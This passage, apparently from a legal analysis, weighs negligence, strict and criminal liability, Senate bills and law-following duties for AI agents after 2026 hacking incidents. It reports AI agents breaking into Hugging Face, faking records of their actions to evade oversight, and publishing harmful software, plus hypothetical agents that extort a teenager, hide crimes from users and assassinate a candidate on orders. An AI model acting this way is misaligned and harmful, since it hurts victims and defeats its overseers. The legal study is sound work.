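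When respondents divided the fault again without the AI system on the list, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it moved at least some of that blame to the user, the victim or both. Some increase is expected, because removing one party and keeping the others in proportion raises every remaining share. The researchers found that the user or victim received more than this proportional increase in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. Some of these changes may reflect inconsistency, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system still on the list.

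In the last stage, some participants learned about a rule with a cut-off, such as one that gives nothing to a victim with 50% of the fault. A calculator converted their percentages into money. The researchers expected them to adjust the percentages to help the victim, but few did. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not heard about one. Together, the cut-offs raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the line by about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost zero to almost 8.

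The participants did not set awards, but a small shift in fault could greatly change what the victim would receive. One participant lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49% but gave almost the same explanation as before. On a $100,000 loss, that would raise the damages from nothing to $51,000. Another raised the AI company's share from 10% to 51%, the threshold at which it would also have to pay the user's share. Most participants kept their percentages on the same side of the cut-off, so in most cases it would have applied even when it left the victim with nothing.

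The participants read a paragraph and decided alone, without hearing evidence or arguing with one another as real jurors do. The study also treated the developer and deployer as a single company, assuming that such companies would settle their shares of liability by contract. It therefore can't be used to predict how a jury would divide fault between Anthropic and Irregular.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. A victim could then collect from the AI company when a user has no money, even if the jury had given the user most of the blame. The proposal would not have helped in the 23 answers where the AI system's blame moved only to the victim, because the victim's own share of the blame reduces the award.

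## The case for stricter civil and criminal liability for companies

Under negligence law, a jury can divide fault among companies only if at least one of them was at fault. Some lawyers think an AI company should pay for harm even when it wasn't at fault, and others want prosecutors to be able to convict it. Both groups agree with Ramakrishnan that liability should fall on companies, but they think negligence law is too lenient.

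One complaint is that negligence law doesn't make companies pay for the harm that remains after they take reasonable care. In the earlier example of a hacking test, reviewing suspicious logs cut the chance of a $10 million break-in from 5% to 1%. The remaining 1% risk costs strangers $100,000 on average. A developer that reviews its logs pays none of this under negligence law, so it has a financial reason to run the test even if the test is worth only $60,000 to it. A court could in theory find it careless to run the test at all, but the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that courts look at how carefully people do something and seldom at how much of it they do. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay the $100,000 itself and would drop the test.

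### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

Judges already apply strict liability to a few activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. The idea goes back to the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and water from it flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay, although only the contractors had been careless.

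Many American courts weigh six factors that the American Law Institute listed in 1977:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would be
- whether reasonable care could remove the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

Most of these factors favor strict liability for blasting with dynamite in a town. Driving kills far more people, but most adults drive, so negligence law governs it. The institute's 2010 version requires only that the activity be uncommon and that it carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

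Courts decide many cases by asking whether reasonable care would have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago, and the cleanup cost almost $1 million. A federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable. The court thought negligence law could deal with the leak because careful maintenance of the car would have prevented it.

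Whether strict liability applies to AI depends a lot on how a court describes the activity. Using an AI agent is far too common to count as abnormally dangerous. Only a few organizations test how well a model can hack with its misuse filters switched off, and that looks more like blasting. But *Indiana Harbor* weighs against strict liability when reasonable care would have removed much of the risk. Hugging Face's best evidence of negligence suggests that it would have, because that evidence is a list of precautions OpenAI could have taken, such as keeping the tests stopped after July 5. Hugging Face's lawyers could argue both theories in the same lawsuit, but strengthening one might weaken the other.

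### Porcaro's ultrahazardous activity

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Duke law professor Porcaro (2026) relies on developers' own statements that their models are quickly getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards will always be imperfect. If they are right, some risk to other people's systems remains whatever anyone does. Porcaro thinks advanced AI fits the description "ultrahazardous," an older word for abnormally dangerous. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciphering the latest research to decide what reasonable care means.

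Porcaro would make the hosting provider and the user of a model jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using it. In July, OpenAI was both host and user. In the PocketOS case, the proposal would let the car-rental businesses sue PocketOS and whichever company hosted Claude. Oddly for a proposal about dangerous models, it would not cover a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, unless the developer also hosted or used the model.

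Porcaro admits that the argument is no "slam-dunk", because courts have built this doctrine around injuries and property damage, not stolen data or lost money. This is a serious problem for Hugging Face, because strict liability would not remove the economic loss rule. Porcaro expects someone to try the argument in court eventually, and suggests that state legislatures could adopt strict liability themselves.

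### Weil's strict liability and punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability at greater length in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in 2027). According to Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Weil puts frontier AI development in the same class as keeping wild animals. No amount of care makes a tiger safe, and Weil thinks the same is true of advanced AI, because nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably do what its developer wants. A negligence claim fails if nothing short of solving that research problem would have prevented the harm, because the developer had no reasonable precaution to take.

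Even strict liability can't make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the court system. Weil would therefore make companies pay for the risk of such disasters in smaller cases, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their illness. But a system that does this might have done something much worse in another setting, and Weil thinks the developer should also pay for having taken that risk.

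The calculation is simple if someone supplies the numbers. Let *p* be the chance of an ordinary accident, *q* the chance of a disaster too large to compensate, and *H* the cost of that disaster. The punitive damages in the ordinary case should be:

D = (q × H) / p

In another example with invented figures, a hacking test has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million break-in and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster's expected cost is $1 million per test. Because only one test in twenty leads to a lawsuit, each successful victim should receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $10 million for the break-in. If the chance of disaster is one in 100,000, the punitive damages rise to $200 million. No jury could tell from the evidence about one break-in which estimate was right, and I doubt that experts could agree.

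Awards on this scale would be hard to obtain under American law. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer would owe none. A legislature could remove that requirement, but the Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be lawful, and $200 million in punitive damages would be twenty times the $10 million in compensation. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court considered the harm a fraud could have done if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the person suing. Weil's proposal is about potential harm to everybody else, so a legislature might have to collect the money as a fee or a fine.

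### Useful work and frank disclosure

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability ignores the benefits a developer can't charge for. For example, a medical AI agent might be worth $100 million a year to society but earn its developer only $30 million. It might also cause $40 million of harm a year, even though the developer takes reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million a year and withdraw the agent, and society would lose a product whose benefits exceeded its harms by $60 million a year. Under negligence law, the developer wouldn't be liable for the harm, so the agent would stay on sale.

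But the patients it injures then bear the $40 million, and they may not be the people who benefit. A government subsidy could keep the product on sale while the developer compensated the injured patients. Courts can't grant subsidies, so Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger against a judge who adopts strict liability alone than against a legislature that could adopt it with a subsidy.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of any tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Under strict liability, Anthropic would have given up most of its defense by notifying the companies Claude had hacked, since it could not argue that it had been careful. But negligence law gives developers a reason not to look for risks in the first place, because a warning in a developer's files helps to show that it was careless. This is partly why Ramakrishnan wants regulators to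 make developers investigate.

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

### Why a company's guilt usually needs a human mind

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia's public sector, sympathizes with Weil's argument but thinks damages are not enough, because they only move money from one party to another. A criminal conviction publicly condemns what the company did. A court can also order the company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation and make it build a compliance program under supervision.

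Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty mind, such as an intention to steal. A company has no mind of its own, so courts use an employee's. In US federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law is narrower and generally requires that a senior manager committed the crime while acting within their authority. Slabe points out that both systems depend on a human being, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager.

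Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the attack on Hugging Face, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider charging attacks like these under the present statute.

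Prosecutors might try to combine what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court allowed in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Some OpenAI staff knew about the message board, and others knew about the takeover of the internal service. But none of them meant to break into Hugging Face, and combining their knowledge doesn't create an intention that none of them had.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, argues that the first developer whose AI agents hacked a stranger could say it hadn't known they might, but that after several incidents no developer can say that. This is a good argument that a developer is reckless if it continues without better safeguards, meaning that it knowingly takes an unjustified risk. However, the hacking law generally requires deliberate access, and the argument is less convincing as proof that the developer intends the next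 break-in.

AI agents can also involve people who don't know they are helping to commit a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for errands. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. If the errand had instead been to deliver a parcel of stolen passports, a courier with no reason to suspect anything would be innocent. The law would ordinarily convict whoever sent the courier, but here the sender would be software, and its user might have asked it only to earn some money. Krook would close this gap partly with strict liability offenses for developers, covering public harm and systemic risks.

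### Two ways to make the company guilty

Mihailis Diamantis would repair the existing rule with a "labor model" of corporate liability. As Slabe describes it, the law would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own if the company controlled the system and benefited from that conduct. A court would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

A prosecutor could make a reasonable case against OpenAI on this basis. The AI agents were running on OpenAI's computers for its research. About 700 of them joined the attack, and that pattern makes the case much stronger than a single break-in by one agent would. OpenAI would answer that it had lost control of the agents by then and that the attack did nothing to improve its results.

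Slabe would instead create a new offense of failing to prevent harm. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes internal use, so the offense would cover a test like OpenAI's.

The company could still avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

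The model for this is section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which makes a large organization guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit the organization. The organization has a defense if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. It has to prove this because it holds the evidence.

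Slabe and Diamantis disagree about what a trial should examine. Under Diamantis's rule, the law would treat a company as having done whatever its AI system did, so good safeguards would not make it innocent. They might still earn it a lower fine, since federal sentencing guidelines give credit for an effective compliance program. The trial for the offense Slabe proposes would mainly be about the safeguards. Slabe also doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a pattern of conduct, given how much work METR's investigation took. And he does not want them to have to fit an AI agent's actions into the definition of an existing crime.

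That last feature makes prosecution easier, but it also makes the offense very different from section 199, which applies only when a person has committed fraud. Slabe's offense is based on harm, and plenty of lawful conduct causes harm. For example, an AI agent that helps a shop undercut its rivals may cost them millions. The statute would have to define which harms count so that developers knew what they were supposed to prevent.

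Slabe also finds American precedents, though none goes as far as the offense Slabe proposes. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. The president could be guilty without taking part in the violation, but the fine was only $250. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate program against money laundering. That is close to an offense of failing to prevent harm, but the failure had to be willful. Slabe's proposed offense would require only a lack of reasonable care, and the company would have to prove that it had taken such care.

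Krook's strict liability offenses would go further, since even a careful developer could be guilty. Slabe accepts strict liability for missing a reporting deadline or skipping a required audit but opposes it for causing serious harm. The Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offenses with modest penalties. Convicting a company that had done everything right would also make a conviction mean less and might discourage useful research. Slabe's defense is meant to avoid discouraging that research, but a developer deciding whether to start a project would have to guess what a jury would later find reasonable.

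### The Senate push for liability

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The bill that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced around the same time is more limited than the strict liability that phrase seems to describe.

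Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the federal hacking law in two main ways, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, what their system could do. The liability would be civil and criminal, and the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

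The rule for developers is essentially negligence with criminal penalties. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. A case like the July attack would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Slabe would require the company to prove that they were reasonable. Under the senators' bill, as Mills describes it, the lack of safeguards is part of the offense, so the prosecution would normally have to prove that they were inadequate.

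The rule for operators is harder to interpret. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk, and current law doesn't regard an AI agent as conscious of anything. If the bill requires the AI agent itself to be reckless, it would bring back the problem it is meant to solve. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan differently, as liability for users who deploy an AI agent recklessly. That version would work better, because a court can decide whether a person or company was reckless.

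The bill's civil liability could matter more to hacked companies than the threat of prison. The hacking law already lets victims sue, but only people who have violated it, and it excludes claims over negligently designed software. Its definition of "loss" includes the cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring data, which is most of what Hugging Face spent. If the bill keeps that definition and lets victims sue developers, victims could recover these costs despite the economic loss rule. Neither Porcaro's nor Weil's strict liability would allow that by itself.

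Ohm asked Congress for something similar. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested a right to sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack, and strict liability when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. Hugging Face could sue under the first proposal but not the second.

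Other bills would change only civil liability. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*), settling whether they count as products, which has divided judges in the chatbot cases. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

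Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). That position depends on existing law being good enough for the lawsuits to succeed, which Hawley and Murphy dispute.

Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. On October 10 Stanciuc described Congress as still drafting bills. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Even if the criminal provisions pass, prosecutors could not use them against OpenAI for the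 July attack, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was not a crime when it happened.

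## The case for placing legal duties on AI agents themselves

The bill that Hawley and Murphy announced would put new duties on the people and companies that build and run AI agents, but the agents themselves would still have no legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues want legislatures to impose such duties on AI agents directly. Anyone who builds or uses an AI agent for high-stakes work would then have to make sure that it obeys the law, even when its user orders it not to.

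The 2025 article is mainly about future AI agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, but most of its arguments apply to any AI agent capable of a serious crime. Its proposal does not require agents to obey every law perfectly. It presents the case for legal duties as strongest for agents that do government work, and leaves open how far to extend them beyond that. It also supports holding developers and users liable, and proposes the duties as an addition to that liability.

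### AI henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about "AI henchmen", agents that do what their principals want and treat the law only as a source of risk to those principals. An AI henchman may obey most laws most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the cargo. But it will break a law whenever doing so serves its principal and the chance of getting caught is low enough.

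Such an AI agent could be a better accomplice than a human. Human accomplices can panic, or testify against the boss in return for a shorter sentence. Prosecutors cannot offer an AI agent that deal because it faces no prison sentence, and its user may be able to erase its memory. The agent could even hide its crimes from the user, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' stories, set in 2028, criminals tell an AI agent to extort cryptocurrency. The agent joins an online chat group under a false name and waits for someone to get rich. A 16-year-old called Kendall posts that his $1,000 investment is now worth more than $100,000. The agent works out who he is, fabricates humiliating pictures of him and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows. Kendall hands over $90,000. The criminals never had to choose him or write to him, so the police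 have less evidence that could lead to them.

Many ordinary people, as well as criminals, might be willing to let their AI agent break the law in small ways for them, and an agent that refuses is worth a little less to them. A developer whose agents always refuse could therefore lose business to one whose agents don't.

A government could do more harm with AI henchmen than a criminal gang could. In a second hypothetical, a president losing an election orders military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. They take control of the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse that order, and they could go to prison for obeying it. A leader who wants to become a dictator currently needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. Replacing them with obedient AI agents would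 remove the risk of refusal.

### Where lawsuits fall short

Lawsuits are a weak protection against a government because governments and their officials are immune from many claims. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. Going without it permanently damages the prisoner's sight. He can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, but the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf.

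Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The statute allows claims only against a "person", which the AI agent is not. The state is immune, and the medical staff believed the forged note. The prisoner could try to sue a human official who carelessly put the AI agent in charge, but this kind of claim requires more than carelessness, so he has nobody to sue.

Private companies have no such immunity, so the argument is weaker for them. O'Keefe and colleagues still see three problems with relying on lawsuits alone. Victims may never discover what an AI agent did, they may be unable to prove what caused their losses, and the company responsible may not have enough money to pay damages. The first problem has already arisen, since two of the organizations that Claude hacked in the spring of 2026 had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

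O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, take a firm position only on AI agents that carry out a government's most coercive work, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. They think it would obviously be better if privately operated agents obeyed the law, but they don't insist on banning those that don't, because police and lawsuits can probably prevent a good deal of harm.

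This helps explain how Ramakrishnan can support law-following AI and also defend negligence as the main rule for developers. Negligence law makes a careless developer pay after someone is hurt, while a law-following AI agent would refuse to do the harm in the first place. States already combine prevention with liability for drivers, who need a license to drive and can be sued if they crash.

### How an AI agent could break the law

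No law currently applies to an AI agent itself, even when it does something that would be illegal for a human. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that this makes little difference in practice, because an agent's actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever its legal status. The lack of legal duties still matters in court, because vicarious liability requires someone to have breached a duty.

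To place legal duties on an AI agent, a statute or court decision would have to make it what O'Keefe and colleagues call a "legal actor". They think this makes sense for AI agents but not for ordinary tools because an AI agent can read a law and change its behavior in response. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but the law might reasonably require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it.

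Under the law of agency, people who act for others already have legal duties of their own. An employee need not obey an illegal order, and one who obeys can't escape liability by blaming the employer. When a company replaces that employee with an AI agent that owes no duties, it removes a check that the rules on employers depend on.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents for duties without personhood in ordinary commercial law. Spanish investment funds are not legal persons, but each has its own tax number and assets, and a claimant can sue one directly. A fund also needs a regulator's approval before it starts business. British unit trusts, another kind of investment fund, work similarly. An AI agent could have the same status, with money set aside to pay fines and a company to represent it. If it kept trying to break the law, a regulator could withdraw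 its license to use computing power.

These examples show that a legal system can impose duties on something that is not a legal person, but not that such a thing can obey them by itself. A Spanish fund has a duty to publish accounts, for example, but it acts only through its managers, so a human being has to publish them.

Mental states are a further difficulty. Most serious crimes require intention or knowledge, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have either. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways around this without choosing one:

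- **Infer it from the evidence.** Courts can't see into human minds either, so they infer intention from what people do. For an AI agent, they could look at its instructions, its training and its behavior. A court might assume that an agent knows anything in the documents it received for the task.
- **Read its reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a court could treat this somewhat like a person's notes.
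- **Leave the mental element out.** A statute could say that an AI agent breaks the law if it does the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

These methods could lead to different answers in the 2026 incidents. Claude Mythos 5 published its harmful software package after persuading itself that it was in a simulation. Judged by its reasoning alone, it may have lacked the knowledge that a hacking offense requires. A court that instead asked what a reasonable person would have expected might find a breach, depending on how much evidence the model had that the internet was real.

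Written reasoning could also become less reliable as evidence if AI agents learned that courts used it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to fake the record of their actions, but METR observed that they did not seem interested in faking their reasoning. Some of them assumed that nobody recorded their reasoning, so they had less motive to fake it.

If an AI agent breached a duty, other people could take legal action over the breach, though nobody would put the agent itself on trial. If a court or legislature extended vicarious liability to AI agents, a victim could sue the company that used the agent, as they could if an employee had broken the law. A regulator could withdraw permission to run the agent. A court could also cancel the result of the breach, for example by releasing a retired couple from a bad loan they signed because the agent lied to them. Congress could go further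 and cancel any official decision made by an AI agent if the agent had not first passed a test of whether it obeyed the law.

### Which laws, and whose reading of them

O'Keefe and colleagues would first require AI agents to follow laws that protect life, liberty and basic rights, such as the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and tort law. They care much more about preventing murder than jaywalking. They also think AI agents might sometimes need to take legal risks, as people do. An AI agent would need a different limit on risk for each kind of law, since a delivery company may accept a 10% chance that its van is parked illegally, but nobody should accept a 10% chance that a package contains a bomb.

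An AI agent could look up the relevant law, apply it to the facts and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. Language models can read statutes and court decisions as they are, so programmers don't have to translate every rule into code. Earlier writers doubted that a computer could follow the law because they thought this translation would be necessary.

An AI agent with legal duties would still need a way to settle doubtful legal questions. It could predict what a court would decide, which would stop it from acting on an eccentric theory of its own. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the prediction must exclude factors such as the agent's ability to bribe the judge or hide the evidence, which would not make a plan legal. The method also fails for rules that seldom reach a court, including many that bind a president.

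If every AI agent closely followed court rulings, a single judge's mistake could change the behavior of millions of them overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country could hear such cases first. Lawmakers would also have to work faster, because AI agents that can't break the law have a strong incentive to find gaps in it.

The law also differs between countries, and an AI agent might run on a server in Ireland, work for a company in Texas and message customers in Indonesia. In a dictatorship, an AI agent that strictly obeyed the law could become a tool of repression, which O'Keefe and colleagues list as a problem they have not solved. These are good reasons to begin with a short list of laws. Most countries forbid fraud, extortion and breaking into other people's computers, so a duty limited to those crimes would cover most of what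 went wrong in 2026 without much need to compare different countries' laws.

O'Keefe and colleagues would rather limit what AI agents do by law than by a developer's own ethics. The staff of an AI company are unelected, and few people share all their values. Their choices can be unpopular, as Google's were in 2024 when its Gemini model drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Laws at least come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

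Hernandez Delgado replies that the law doesn't avoid the problem of values. Suppose a debt collector must send a written warning before suing. An AI agent might try to keep the debtor from seeing it by sending it to an old email address that is technically still valid. This obeys the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. To follow the purpose, an agent would have to judge what the warning is for, which Hernandez Delgado thinks brings back the moral disputes the proposal was supposed to avoid.

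The objection is partly right, but judges regularly interpret the purposes of statutes, and their decisions are public. An AI agent could learn from those decisions that a warning must be likely to reach the debtor. Applying them to a new case would take some judgment, but much less than working out from scratch how to treat debtors fairly.

### Proof before deployment

O'Keefe and colleagues would enforce the duty mainly through the design of AI agents. A well-designed agent would refuse an illegal order whatever the penalty for obeying it, much as a speed bump slows a driver who would ignore a speed limit. The law already applies a form of this approach to companies. States charter corporations only for lawful purposes, directors must watch for lawbreaking by employees, and a court can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law.

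A legislature could place the duty to ensure good design on people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. It could require reasonable care, which would be close to present negligence law, or it could make a deployer strictly liable if an agent turned out not to be law-following. For government work, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund AI agents only if the agency has first shown, by a specified test, that they obey the law.

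They are less certain about requiring private developers to get a regulator's approval, as drug companies must, because this requirement could hold back useful products and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule would make developers publish which laws their AI agents follow and how well those agents do in tests. There are also technical options, such as government AI agents that refuse to deal with uncertified agents, or processors designed to run only certified ones.

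All this depends on a test that works, and a convincing one would have to be large. If an AI agent breaks the law in a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a regulator to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%, which requires about 3/*p* tests without a violation. To show that an agent breaks the law in fewer than one task in 10,000, the regulator would need about 30,000 such tests. Even then, an agent that performed a million tasks a day might break the law in almost 100 of them. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work.

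A rule about deployment might not cover the July attack, because OpenAI had not deployed the research model that drove the attack and was running it to test its capabilities. A regulator can't require proof that every AI agent is obedient before anyone tests it, because that proof comes from testing. The rules would need an exception for testing, and the developer would have to make sure that a disobedient agent couldn't escape.

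### An order to break into a rival's system

Suppose a sales manager at a flooring company tells an AI agent to break into a rival's server and copy its prices. Existing law handles this fairly well. The manager intended the break-in and has therefore committed a crime. The rival can sue the manager, and probably the company too, because the manager was acting at work for the company's benefit. The agent is only a tool. A legal duty on the agent would hardly change who pays, but an agent that obeyed it would refuse to break in. This would prevent a harm that the rival might never have discovered and so never sued over.

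Now suppose the manager writes only, "Find out what they charge. I don't care how." The AI agent tries the rival's website, finds no prices there and breaks into the server. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the manager intended a crime. The rival could sue for negligence, but its only loss is the cost of investigating the break-in, which the economic loss rule may prevent it from recovering.

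If the hacking law applied to AI agents, this one would have broken it. The flooring company could then be vicariously liable, as it might be for an eager human assistant who did the same thing. The rival could claim its investigation costs, which the hacking law covers. This part of the proposal would probably help a hacked business most. But Congress would have to extend the hacking law to AI agents, and either Congress or the courts would have to treat the company like an employer. The Hawley–Murphy bill might produce a similar result more simply if it let victims sue operators and developers.

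In a third version, the manager tells the AI agent that the rival has hired the flooring company's IT team to test its security. If that is true, the break-in is legal. The commands are the same as before, so the agent can't tell from them whether the break-in is authorized. It should ask for a signed authorization and confirm it with the rival. If the manager forged the document well enough to fool a careful human expert, it would make sense to blame only the manager.

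### Deterrence, excuses and a duty on developers instead

Critics can fairly object that punishment doesn't deter an AI agent, which has no fear of prison and no savings to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues largely agree, so they rely on designing agents to follow the law. They draw on Oliver Wendell Holmes, who imagined a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of the consequences of breaking it, and H. L. A. Hart, who replied that many people accept legal rules as a guide to what they should do. An AI henchman resembles Holmes's bad man, except that it takes into account its principal's punishment instead of its own. Developers can try to build an agent that behaves more like the people Hart described, whether or not it accepts the law in any deeper sense.

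Hernandez Delgado mentions one attempt to motivate an AI agent directly. Gabriel Weil, who also argues for strict liability, has drafted a plan in which trusted people would hold contractual rights on an AI agent's behalf and promise to give it what it asked for if it behaved well. The agent could not enforce the promise. The plan also assumes that the agent wants something enough to behave well to get it, and nobody has shown that this is true.

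A second worry is that a developer could use the AI agent's duty as an excuse. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users would have their own duty to make sure the agent obeyed the law, so the agent's breach would count against them. That is the right rule, but a legislature would have to write it carefully. Employers are not normally liable when an employee causes harm while on personal business, and a company might argue that its AI agent had done the equivalent. OpenAI, for example, could say that attacking Hugging Face was not part of its agents' job.

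Juries could create another loophole by assigning fault to an AI agent that has no money. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some people assigned fault to an AI system when they could. If a jury assigned 30% of the fault to the agent, and each defendant paid only its own share, the victim would lose 30% of the damages. A statute could prevent this by adding the agent's share to that of the company using it, as courts already do with employees.

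The most serious objection is that lawmakers could get the same result by regulating developers alone. A statute could require developers to build AI agents that don't do anything that would be illegal for a human, and nobody would have to decide whether software can owe a duty. O'Keefe calls this the "fictive" approach, because the AI agent is subject to the law only as a fiction. He acknowledges that this approach is easier to introduce, but in at least some cases he prefers giving AI agents actual duties.

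O'Keefe's main reason for placing legal duties on AI agents is that they will become harder to compare with humans. An agent might copy itself a thousand times, talk to hundreds of people at once or delete its own memory. A judge would have to ask whether a human who did something no human can do would have broken the law. The attack on Hugging Face already raises a similar question. If one agent knew the logins on the message board were stolen and another used them without knowing, did the second act innocently, or should the law treat hundreds of copies of one model as a single actor?

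Imposing a duty on AI agents doesn't answer that question either, but it would let a legislature or court answer it for AI agents without changing the rules for people. O'Keefe adds that some future laws will apply only to AI agents, such as a rule about when an agent may copy itself, so nobody can ask whether a human would have broken them. But a legislature could instead prohibit developers from releasing an AI agent that copies itself without permission. This second argument therefore supports actual duties less than the first does.

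His third reason is that employers are vicariously liable only for real torts. That is true, but a legislature willing to create duties for AI agents could just as easily make a company liable when its AI agent does something that would be a tort for a human. Ramakrishnan's own proposal to widen developers' duty of care works much like this.

The fictive approach would probably work for now in cases of hacking, fraud and extortion, because a jury can still compare how AI agents commit these wrongs with how humans do. Actual duties would become more useful as that comparison becomes harder to make, or if AI agents replaced the government officials the law now relies on to refuse illegal orders.

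### Tests of whether AI agents obey

Either approach requires AI agents that obey the law in practice, and two sets of tests published in 2026 suggest that many don't do so by default. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, asked AI agents to scrape popular websites, which means copying their content automatically. Of the 1,895 sites in the study, 1,626 prohibited this in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone. The researchers varied the instructions and counted how often each AI agent obeyed the ban:

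| Model | Plain request to scrape | Rules pasted in, with a strong legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
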